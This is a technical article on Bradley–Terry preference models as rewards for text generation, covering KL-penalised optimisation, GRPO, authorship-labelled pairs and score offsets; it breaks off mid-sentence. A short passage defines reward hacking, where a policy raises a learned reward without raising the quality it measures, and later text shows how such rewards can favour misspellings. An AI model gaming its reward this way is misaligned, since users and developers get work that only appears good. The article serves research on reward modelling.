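# Bradley–Terry preference models as rewards for text generation, and the role of score centering

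## How does a preference model become a reward for text generation?

A preference model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score that should be higher for responses people would prefer. Developers of language models use this score as a reward, the quantity that a training method tries to increase, so many of them call the network a reward model. The language model that generates the text is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the rule by which a system picks its actions. Here the actions are tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

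Preference models are used as rewards because nobody can write down a formula for good prose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. A program can check an answer to the question but not the poems. A reader can usually pick a favourite poem, though, and a preference model needs only a large number of such choices. One variant pairs a text written by a person with a sample from the policy and always treats the person's text as preferred, so no reader has to choose.

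In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned a reward from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour in Atari games and simulated robots. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) divided the process into three steps: collect comparisons of summaries, fit a reward model to them, then optimise the policy against that model's output.

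### From match results to scores

The statistics underneath are much older. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s. Each item $i$ (a sports team, a wine, a text) has a positive strength $p_i$, and the probability that $i$ wins against $j$ is its share of the two strengths:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

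A team of strength 3 beats a team of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths have to stay positive, which is a nuisance for a neural network whose output can be any number, so the usual move is to work with their logarithms. Setting $r_i = \log p_i$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

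The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to one half. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Elo ratings in chess use the same model on a different scale.

Assigning each text a single number is a strong assumption. If text A beats text B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, the model implies that A beats C with odds of 9 to 1. It cannot represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Readers may well produce such cycles, since one comparison can depend on accuracy and the next on charm. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

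The Bradley–Terry model suits teams more naturally than texts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast the training of a preference model with a chatbot leaderboard, where people vote between the answers of competing systems. One such leaderboard had 130 competitors and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each competitor played over 26,000 matches on average. Bradley and Terry had this kind of situation in mind. In a typical training set for a preference model, however, each text appears in only one comparison. A set of $N$ texts therefore supplies $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate strengths takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. The policy will also write texts that appear in no comparison.

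Instead of estimating a separate strength for each text, we can compute the score from the text's features. Statisticians used this approach in sport to rate teams that had not yet played. A 1973 extension of the Bradley–Terry model made the score a weighted sum of each competitor's known features. Fitting the model then becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two competitors' features. A preference model uses the same regression but computes the score with a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

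Sun and colleagues also show that, under smoothness assumptions, a network that minimises this kind of loss recovers the true differences in reward, with an error that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The bound on this error loosens as the preference probability approaches 0 or 1. When one text wins nearly every time, a small error in the probability corresponds to a large error in the score difference, so Sun and colleagues advise comparing texts fairly close in quality.

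### The network and its loss

To build the scorer, developers start from a language model that already exists. Such a model turns the text into a long list of numbers at each token, the hidden state, and a final layer converts each hidden state into probabilities for the next token. As Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes it, the developer removes that final layer and puts a linear projection in its place:

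$$r(x, y) = w^\top h_{\text{last}}(x, y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the text, $h_{\text{last}}$ the hidden state at the last token, $w$ a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ a constant. The last token is the natural place to compute the score because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only the hidden state there can depend on the whole text. The network scores the two texts of a pair separately. These networks range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters. Roitman (2026) and Lambert (2026) both treat this Bradley–Terry design as standard.

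Training then follows from the probability formula. Write $y_w$ for the preferred text of a pair, $y_l$ for the other, and $d = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$ for the margin between their scores. The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the preference people actually expressed:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d)$$

Suppose the preferred text scores 2 and the other scores 0. The margin is 2, the predicted probability is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, and the loss is $-\log 0.881 = 0.127$. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.119 and the loss rises to 2.127.

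The derivative of the loss is $-(1 - \sigma(d))$ with respect to the preferred text's score and $+(1 - \sigma(d))$ with respect to the other score, where $\sigma(d)$ is the predicted probability of the observed preference. A training step therefore pushes the preferred text's score up and the other score down equally hard, and it pushes harder when that probability is lower.

| Margin $d$ | Predicted probability | Loss | Force on each score |
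|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The table shows that the force is largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, although Roitman writes that it is largest for pairs with similar scores. The force also never quite reaches zero, so however well the model separates a pair, separating it a little more still lowers the loss.

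That is the force on the scores. The change to the network itself has a further ingredient, which Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out. For the network's parameters $\theta$ the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = (\sigma(d) - 1)\, \nabla_\theta \big( r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) \big)$$

and the second factor depends on how differently the network represents the two texts. If their hidden states nearly coincide, the two gradients nearly cancel and the update is weak, even when the model has the order wrong. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with almost the same prediction error and found that the size of the update still rose steadily with the distance between the hidden states. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the weakest updates went to the reasoning pairs, where the rejected text may differ from the chosen one by a single logical slip. Weighting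 each pair by the inverse of its distance improved results on those pairs by more than 5%. So the loss does not treat all mistakes alike. It learns fastest from pairs whose texts look very different to the network, whether or not the difference is the one that mattered to the reader.

### Best-of-n

The simplest way to use a trained preference model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which doesn't change the policy. The policy generates $n$ texts for the same prompt, the preference model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Rejection sampling, a similar method, also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring texts, commonly selected from 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

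Best-of-$n$ only requires the right text to have the highest score, so any transformation that preserves the order of the scores would select the same text. Sun and colleagues build on this point to argue that the Bradley–Terry form isn't necessary, since an ordinary classifier that gets the order right would work as well. Their argument holds for selection, but not for the next use of the score, where the distances between scores also matter.

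### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a text, the preference model scores it, and the training algorithm updates the policy's weights to make the text's tokens more probable if the score was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy and usually trains an additional network to predict the expected score.

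Left to itself, this process can carry the policy a long way from ordinary language. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the policy move further from its starting point brought higher reward and less natural text. The usual remedy is a charge for the distance travelled, and according to Lambert most implementations still use one in 2026. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting policy, the objective is

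$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ r(x, y) \big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big( \pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \big)$$

The first term is the average score of the texts that the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over those same texts, of $\log \big( \pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$, so it is large when the policy favours texts that its starting version would rarely have written. A larger $\beta$ penalises this divergence more heavily.

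This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's texts, so they combine into one. Dividing by $\beta$ and flipping the sign turns the task into minimising the average of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(y), \qquad \text{where } q(y) = e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The function $q$ is almost a probability distribution over texts. It becomes one after division by its own sum over all texts, $Z(x)$, and since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, that division only adds a constant. What remains is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this new distribution, which is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore

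$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left( \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} \right)$$

The optimal policy is the starting policy with each text's probability reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose a policy can write only two texts, one with score 2 and probability 0.1, the other with score 0 and probability 0.9. At $\beta = 1$, the better text gets a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and its probability rises to 0.45. At $\beta = 0.5$, its weight is about 55 and its probability is 0.86. Doubling every score at $\beta = 1$ would have the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the spread of the scores affects how far the policy moves from its starting point. A text with zero probability under the starting policy stays at zero whatever its score.

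Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. PPO and similar algorithms use sampling to approach the solution, and in practice their result may be far from it.

### Group-relative training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024, does away with PPO's extra network. The policy writes a group of $G$ texts for one prompt, and the group itself supplies the standard of comparison. The advantage of text $i$, meaning the number that says how strongly to encourage or discourage it, is its standardised score:

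$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token of the text receives the same advantage. The usual implementation adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

Four texts with scores 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do four texts with scores 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation erases the difference between a group in which one text is clearly better and a group to which the preference model gives nearly equal scores. When the scores are learned, such small gaps may be mostly noise. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but skips the division. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this reduces the weight of prompts that yield one success among many failures, and those prompts can be the most instructive.

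### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the learned reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure. It is possible because the preference model is estimated from a limited set of comparisons, so a search for high-scoring texts will find texts the model overrates as well as good ones.

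## What does the model learn from pairs of human text and the policy's own samples?

A developer builds pairs of human text and policy samples by cutting passages from a corpus after their openings. In each pair, the writer's own continuation is the preferred text, and the policy's continuation of the same opening is the dispreferred one. The labels depend on who wrote each text rather than on an annotator's choice. Xue, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Flow of Spans*, trained part of the reward for their text generator on such pairs. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used the same Bradley–Terry loss with answers from GPT-5-Chat in place of human text.

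The pairs are easy to collect because every passage in the corpus yields one. The labels correctly record which text a human wrote, but that text may often not be the better of the two.

### Where the sigmoid comes from

For annotated pairs, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry formula from assumptions about how people choose. It assumes that each text has a fixed true value for its prompt, and that an annotator perceives this value plus a personal bias for or against the text, then picks the text with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers text $a$ to text $b$ is the sigmoid of $a$'s true value minus $b$'s. A normal distribution would give the slightly different curve of Thurstone's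 1927 model.

Without annotators there are no biases to make assumptions about. The sigmoid now follows from Bayes' rule, and an appendix to *RLVF* (2024) gives the derivation for pairs in which one policy writes the preferred text and another policy writes the dispreferred one. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a person continues prompt $x$ with text $y$, and from here on let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy does. Draw one text from each source, shuffle them, and call them $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is the human text, the likelihood of this pair is $p(a)\,q(b)$. If $b$ is, the likelihood is $p(b)\,q(a)$. Both arrangements were equally probable before anyone looked, so

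$$P(a \text{ is human}) = \frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b) + p(b)\,q(a)} = \sigma\!\left( \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)} \right)$$

where the second step divides top and bottom by $p(a)\,q(b)$.

Averaged over many pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the true one. A network flexible enough to get there has the score

$$s^*(x, y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C(x)$$

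As with any Bradley–Terry score, the offset $C(x)$ can be any number.

The Bradley–Terry form only approximates human preferences, but it is exact for authorship labels. Authorship probabilities can't form cycles, because each text has the same ratio $p/q$ in every comparison. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry form, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution the texts are drawn from. That result does not apply to authorship labels, but their ideal scores depend on the sampling more directly, through $q$. If the developer trains the same network against a better policy, the ideal scores change.

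The score measures how much more often people write a text than the policy does, not how often people write it. Suppose people produce one continuation with probability 0.02 and the policy produces it with probability 0.01, while a second continuation has probabilities 0.001 and 0.0001. Ignoring the offset, the first scores $\log 2 = 0.69$ and the second scores $\log 10 = 2.30$, although people write the second one-twentieth as often. Given this pair, an ideal model would put odds of 5 to 1 on the second being the human text. A stock phrase that people and the policy use equally often scores zero.

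The same formula says something about the spread of the scores. If the offset cancels, the average margin between a human reference and a policy sample is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

so the ideal scores lie far apart when the policy writes very differently from people and close together when it writes almost like them. Length matters too. The log-ratio of a text is a sum of one term per token, and small differences add up. If a human reference gains 0.1 per token on average, then over 200 tokens its log-ratio is 20, which means odds of nearly 500 million to 1. No realistic training set contains enough pairs to tell odds of 500 million from odds of 5 million. For long texts, then, the network may well learn which of the two is human without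 learning the ratio, and the size of its scores will depend on things like how long training ran.

### What the policy turns into

Now use this score as the reward, with $q$ as the starting policy. The solution of the KL-penalised problem reweights the starting policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; q(y \mid x) \left( \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

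The offset multiplies every text's weight by the same factor, so normalisation removes it. At $\beta = 1$ the two $q$'s cancel as well, and the best policy is $p$, the distribution of human text. A larger $\beta$ puts the best policy between $q$ and $p$, and a smaller one puts it past $p$.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible continuations, A and B. The policy writes each half the time, so $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, while people write A 80% of the time, so $p = (0.8, 0.2)$. The ratios $p/q$ are 1.6 and 0.4. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are $0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.8$ and $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, which match the human shares. At $\beta = 0.5$ the ratios are squared, so the weights become 1.28 and 0.08. The trained policy then writes A with probability $1.28/1.36 = 0.94$, and B's share falls to about 0.06, below its human share of 0.2.

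In that example the overshoot favours the text that people write most often, but it doesn't always. If $q = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $p = (0.8, 0.2)$, B is still the minority choice among people, but the policy underuses it, so B has the higher ratio $p/q$.

| $\beta$ | Share of A when the policy starts at 0.5 and people write it at 0.8 | Share of B when the policy starts at 0.1 and people write it at 0.2 |
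|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.997 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy ends up producing only a text that one person in five would have written. It has overshot human writing by exaggerating the ways in which human writing differed from its own.

*RLVF* tests the theory in a small experiment with 100 possible actions and two overlapping distributions over them, one a shifted copy of the other. Fitting one score per action to 100 million pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss recovered the predicted log-ratio. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy matched the preferred distribution, and smaller values of $\beta$ exaggerated the difference between the two distributions. The paper's language-model experiments used $\beta = 0.1$. Exaggeration was arguably welcome there because the preferred text was an answer revised to follow a user's feedback,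 and the aim was to make the model follow that feedback. It's harder to see why anyone would want ten times the difference when the preferred distribution is simply human prose.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) inverts the solution to the KL-penalised objective to show that any reward can be written as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for that reward. The authorship score has this form, with $p$ as the optimal policy and $\beta = 1$.

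This raises an awkward question. If the goal is $p$, and the developer has samples from $p$ on disk, why not simply fine-tune the policy on the human texts? That also has $p$ as its optimum. The difference appears when the network cannot represent $p$ exactly. Fine-tuning minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, which punishes the policy for giving low probability to anything people write. Substituting the log-ratio into the reinforcement learning objective at $\beta = 1$ gives

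$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q) = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

which punishes the policy for writing things people wouldn't. Chi and colleagues illustrated the contrast with a teacher that had several separate peaks over ten possible outputs and a student that could form only one peak. The fine-tuned student spread itself across all the outputs. The student trained against a discriminator settled on a peak it could reach. For a small language model imitating writers far more capable than itself, the second behaviour seems preferable, though it gives up variety.

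### What breaks the exact result

The derivation assumes that the starting policy and the source of the dispreferred texts are the same distribution. If they differ, $q$ no longer cancels at $\beta = 1$, and the optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot p/q$ after normalisation. They can differ by accident, for instance when the developer excludes unlikely words when generating the samples but not when training the policy.

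A change to the loss has a similar effect. Some versions subtract a constant $m$ from the margin, so that the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(d - m)$ and the model must put the human reference ahead by more than $m$ to earn a low loss. Let $R$ be the true odds that $a$, and not $b$, is the human text. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$R = \frac{1 + e^{\,d - m}}{1 + e^{-d - m}}$$

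With $m = 0$ the right-hand side reduces to $e^d$, so $d = \log R$ as before. With $m = 1$ it doesn't, and the constant causes an overshoot of its own. In the first two-text example, where $R = 4$, the fitted margin rises from 1.39 to about 2.15, and the policy at $\beta = 1$ then writes A with probability 0.90 instead of 0.80.

With more than two texts, the Bradley–Terry form loses the exactness it had with authorship labels, because the margins required for different pairs can conflict. At $m = 1$, odds of 4 require a margin of 2.15 and odds of 16 require 3.72. If the odds are 4 for $a$ over $b$ and 4 for $b$ over $c$, they are 16 for $a$ over $c$, which requires a margin of 3.72. But the first two margins add up to 4.31. No set of scores satisfies all three pairs, so the network learns a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs.

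### Human-like and better

The authorship score can only reflect differences in how often a feature appears in human text and in the policy's samples, whereas an annotator can prefer a text for any reason, including a quality that is rare in both. Suppose people misspell a certain name in 2% of their texts and the policy does so in 0.5%. Other things equal, the misspelling then raises the reward by $\log 4 = 1.39$. A factual error that people and the policy make equally often does not change the reward. The reward has no term for quality, so it favors good writing only where people produce it more often than the policy does.

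*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model in two stages. The model first learns to tell the outputs of different policies apart without human labels, a skill the paper calls "criterion-agnostic". It then learns which differences people care about from human rankings. Training on authorship alone uses only something like the first stage, with the human text always labeled as preferred.

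Imitation also limits how well a policy can perform. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added learned preferences to demonstrations because a game-playing agent that copies a human can match the human but not significantly exceed them. A small $\beta$ moves the policy beyond $p$ along every difference between the human text and the policy's samples, including the misspelled name, so it isn't a good way around this limit.

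The same loss can reflect quality when someone has sorted the examples by outcome. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) applies it to courses of medical treatment. The preferred set contains expert trajectories and those of patients who stayed stable, the dispreferred set contains those of patients who went into shock, and the method compares every preferred trajectory with every dispreferred one. The dispreferred trajectories had bad outcomes, whereas a policy sample is dispreferred only because the policy wrote it.

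### Do human references deserve to win?

Labeling pairs by authorship assumes that the human reference is the better text. Raters can test this by comparing the two texts without knowing which is the reference. The share of comparisons that the reference wins is the share of pairs labeled correctly.

The assumption that human text is better than the policy's samples was safe in 2017. In *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2017), judges gave human-written Chinese poems an average score of 6.69, compared with 4.52 for poems from the paper's own generator and 3.58 for those from an earlier one. By 2020 the assumption had begun to fail. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used Reddit posters' own summaries of their posts as references. Raters preferred the reference to a purely supervised model's summary 57% of the time, but preferred it to the summary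 of a much smaller model trained on human feedback only 39% of the time. The larger feedback-trained model still won about 65% of comparisons with the references after a correction for length. For news articles, raters preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked by hand.

Recent studies disagree about whether readers prefer human or model text. The results most favourable to human writers come from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), in which crowd workers ranked a human reference against summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. The references won between 66% and 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but lower than GPT and Claude for coherence. The human advantage in informativeness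 and faithfulness grew when the references were freshly written. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because a single overall judgement lets fluency stand in for content. That can't be the whole explanation, since their own win rates also come from overall rankings. The quality of the references probably matters at least as much.

Human texts did worse in other comparisons. For *References Matter* (2025), three master's students in computational linguistics judged summaries of 48 documents, and the models' summaries typically scored above the human ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated translations of deliberately difficult documents, mostly with professional annotators marking errors. The human reference reached the top group of systems for only six of 15 language pairs. In *GDPval*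 (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), industry professionals compared models' work with that of experienced colleagues on 220 tasks from their own occupations, taking over an hour per comparison on average. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of cases. Scores on that benchmark were rising with each new model, so the share has probably grown since.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that human raters judged human and generated stories to be similar in quality. Only two of eleven dimensions, authenticity and elaboration, differed significantly, and both favoured the models. A language model acting as judge strongly preferred the generated stories. A preference model trained to score human text above generated text would prefer the human stories just as strongly, and on this evidence neither model's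 preferences would match those of readers.

Knowing who wrote a text can also change which text readers prefer. *LLM or Human?* (2026) gave readers three versions of research abstracts: one written by a person, one written by a model, and one written by a person and edited by a model. Overall, 45% preferred the edited version, against 27–28% for each of the others. Nearly all of that preference came from readers who had been told who wrote each version. Among readers who had to guess, the differences were not significant.

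So labelling the reference as better is reasonable when the policy is weak and the references come from careful writers, as when a small generator learns from encyclopaedia articles. For a strong policy, this label would be wrong in perhaps a third to a half of pairs, and the errors don't average out. If references tend to be less coherent than the samples, the loss trains the network to give coherent text lower scores. Liu and colleagues also found that the human summaries consistently used a more varied vocabulary and more deeply nested sentences, and followed the order of the source less closely. A network could use these differences in form to separate many pairs without assessing factual accuracy.

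### Adversarial ancestors

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in 2014. Training alternates between two networks, a discriminator that learns to tell real examples from generated ones and a generator that learns from the discriminator's output. The method suited images better than text, because gradients can pass through pixels to the generator but not through the choice of a discrete word. SeqGAN, published in 2017, got around this by treating each word as an action and the discriminator's score for the finished text as a reward. Adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed in 2016, uses a similar method for behaviour, with a discriminator that separates an expert's actions from the learner's.

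These discriminators gave a yes-or-no judgment on one example at a time. RankGAN, by Lin and colleagues, instead ranks each sentence against a set of competing sentences by how similar its features are to those of a human-written reference sentence. The ranker learns to place human sentences above generated ones, and the generator gets more reward when its sentences rank higher. On artificial sequences from a known source, where a lower score means a closer match to that source, RankGAN scored 8.25, compared with 8.74 for SeqGAN and 9.04 for ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

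The exact loss appeared a year later in work on images. In *The relativistic discriminator*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) noticed that once the generator is good, a standard discriminator tends to classify nearly everything as real, although half of its inputs are fake. Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed scoring a real and a fake image together and minimising $-\log \sigma(C(x_r) - C(x_f))$, where $C$ is the network's raw score, $x_r$ the real image and $x_f$ the fake one. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with authorship as the label. The paper interprets the sigmoid as the probability that the real image is "more realistic" than the fake and doesn't mention preference. For authorship pairs, "more realistic" is a more accurate description than "preferred".

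*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) learns a reward from human demonstrations without a discriminator, by looking for the reward whose KL-penalised optimal policy makes those demonstrations most probable. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward, the result is $\beta \log(p/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. This is the authorship score multiplied by $\beta$, so the optimal policy is $p$ for any $\beta$, with no overshoot.

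Chi and colleagues compared the pairwise loss with cross-entropy, the older loss that treats each text separately, while retraining the discriminator alongside a student model of 3 billion parameters. The pairwise loss led to higher GPT-4o scores, with 48.9 against 47.9 on their main test set and 47.9 against 46.4 on the others. Cross-entropy, however, gives the discriminator's score a meaningful zero. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of human and generated texts for each prompt, its ideal raw score is $\log(p/q)$, which is zero when both sources are equally likely to have written the text. The pairwise loss recovers the same differences between texts but leaves the offset $C(x)$ free.

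## What does the pairwise loss leave undetermined, and how does score centering settle it?

Suppose one preference model gives a human reference a score of 7 and a policy sample a score of 5, while another model gives the same two texts 1 and −1. Both margins are 2, so both models have a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.127 on this pair, and no further comparisons can show which model has its zero in the right place. The same holds for any function $C(x)$ of the prompt. If $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)$, then

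$$r'(x, y_w) - r'(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

and the loss depends on nothing but this difference. The constant could be 6 for one prompt and −40 for the next.

According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a Bradley–Terry score that exactly fits the preferences for a single prompt is unique up to an additive constant. This assumes that a chain of comparisons links all the texts. If a prompt has only two pairs and they share no text, a different constant can be added to each pair's scores without changing the training loss. Such pairs' scores are related only through the network, which computes every score with the same weights and so tends to give similar texts similar scores.

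### Why the offset drifts

The loss gradients with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, so they sum to zero and the data do not constrain the offset. In the final layer, $r = w^\top h + b$, the constant $b$ cancels in every margin. Its gradient is therefore exactly zero, and it keeps its initial value unless another part of training changes it.

The offset can still move, because the weights $w$ affect both scores. One gradient step with learning rate $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon\,(1 - \sigma(d))(h_w - h_l)$ to $w$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states of the preferred and the dispreferred text. Multiplying this change by the average of the two hidden states gives the change in the pair's mean score:

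$$\epsilon\,(1 - \sigma(d))\;\frac{\|h_w\|^2 - \|h_l\|^2}{2}$$

Each such step raises the mean score if human references produce longer hidden-state vectors than policy samples do, and lowers it if they produce shorter ones. The length of a hidden state need not be related to quality, and the loss contains no term that would bring the mean back. The offset is therefore determined by factors unrelated to preferences.

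### What fixes the spread

The spread of the scores is a different matter, because the data can determine it. Suppose readers compare the same two texts many times and prefer one of them in a share $p$ of the comparisons. The average loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-d)$$

and its derivative is $\sigma(d) - p$, which is zero when $d = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$. A text that wins 80% of the time should lead by 1.39, and one that wins 99% of the time should lead by 4.60. A larger margin would lower the loss on the comparisons that the favourite wins but raise it by more on the ones that it loses. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, prove the general version, in which the estimated scores converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, once a constraint has fixed the offset.

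Disagreement in the labels keeps the margin finite. When all the labels agree, $p = 1$ and the formula gives an infinite margin. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. A win probability of 1 and an infinite difference in strength fit those games best and so minimize the loss, although neither is plausible.

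Lester Ford worked out the exact condition for finite estimates in 1957. However one divides the competitors into two groups, at least one member of each group must have beaten a member of the other. Pairs of human references and policy samples violate this condition. If all the references are in one group and all the samples in the other, no sample has ever won, because the developer labelled every reference as preferred. The only exception is a text that appears in both roles, written by a person in one pair and generated by the policy in another. That can happen with a stock phrase of five words, but practically never with a passage of 200 tokens.

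The ideal authorship score, $\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$, is finite whenever people and the policy can both produce the text. But that score minimises the loss averaged over every pair that could occur, and a training set contains only a sample of them. If a network ranks every pair in the sample correctly, doubling its final weights $w$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair. This can be repeated indefinitely, so the network's best margins on that sample are infinite.

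### How fast margins grow

The growth is slow, because the push on each score weakens as the margin widens. As an idealised case, treat the two scores as free numbers that each move at a speed equal to the force on them. The margin then grows at the rate $2/(1 + e^d)$. Starting from zero, it satisfies

$$d + e^d = 1 + 2t$$

after time $t$, so it is roughly the logarithm of the training time. It reaches 5 after about 76 units of time and 10 after about 11,000. A real network changes its hidden states as well as its final weights, so its margins follow a different timetable, but they have no finite value at which to stop.

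In practice, margins stop growing mostly because the developer stops training. Xie and colleagues trained their reward models for one epoch, or one pass through the data. TRL, a widely used library for post-training language models, defaults to three epochs and no weight decay, according to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* page. Weight decay would limit the scores by shrinking the weights a little at each step. The amount of training therefore affects the spread of the scores, which in turn affects how far the policy moves. Two developers with the same data and the same $\beta$ could get noticeably different policies because one trained the preference model for longer.

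A few misranked training pairs are enough to stop the margin from growing. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and it ranked 98.89% of 14,181 pairs correctly. If a model gave every pair a margin of the same size and misranked 1.11% of its training pairs, the loss would be lowest at a margin of $\log(0.9889/0.0111) = 4.49$. That accuracy doesn't carry over to pairs of human and generated text, but long texts contain many small clues about who wrote them, and there is little reason to expect authorship to be harder to detect than a mathematical mistake.

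### The role of distance

When the labels don't limit the margins, other things decide which margins grow most. One is the distance between the two texts' hidden states, on which the size of the gradient depends, as described earlier. For the weights of the final layer, Xie and colleagues give an exact relation:

$$\|\nabla_w L\| = (1 - \sigma(d))\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

For the rest of the network, the product is only an upper bound, and it holds only if the hidden states change smoothly with the parameters. The bound still seems to be a good guide. In Xie and colleagues' measurements, the distance had a correlation of 0.93 with the full quantity for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

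The effect on the margin is stronger than the effect on the gradient. Because the margin is $w^\top(h_w - h_l)$, the step described above raises it by

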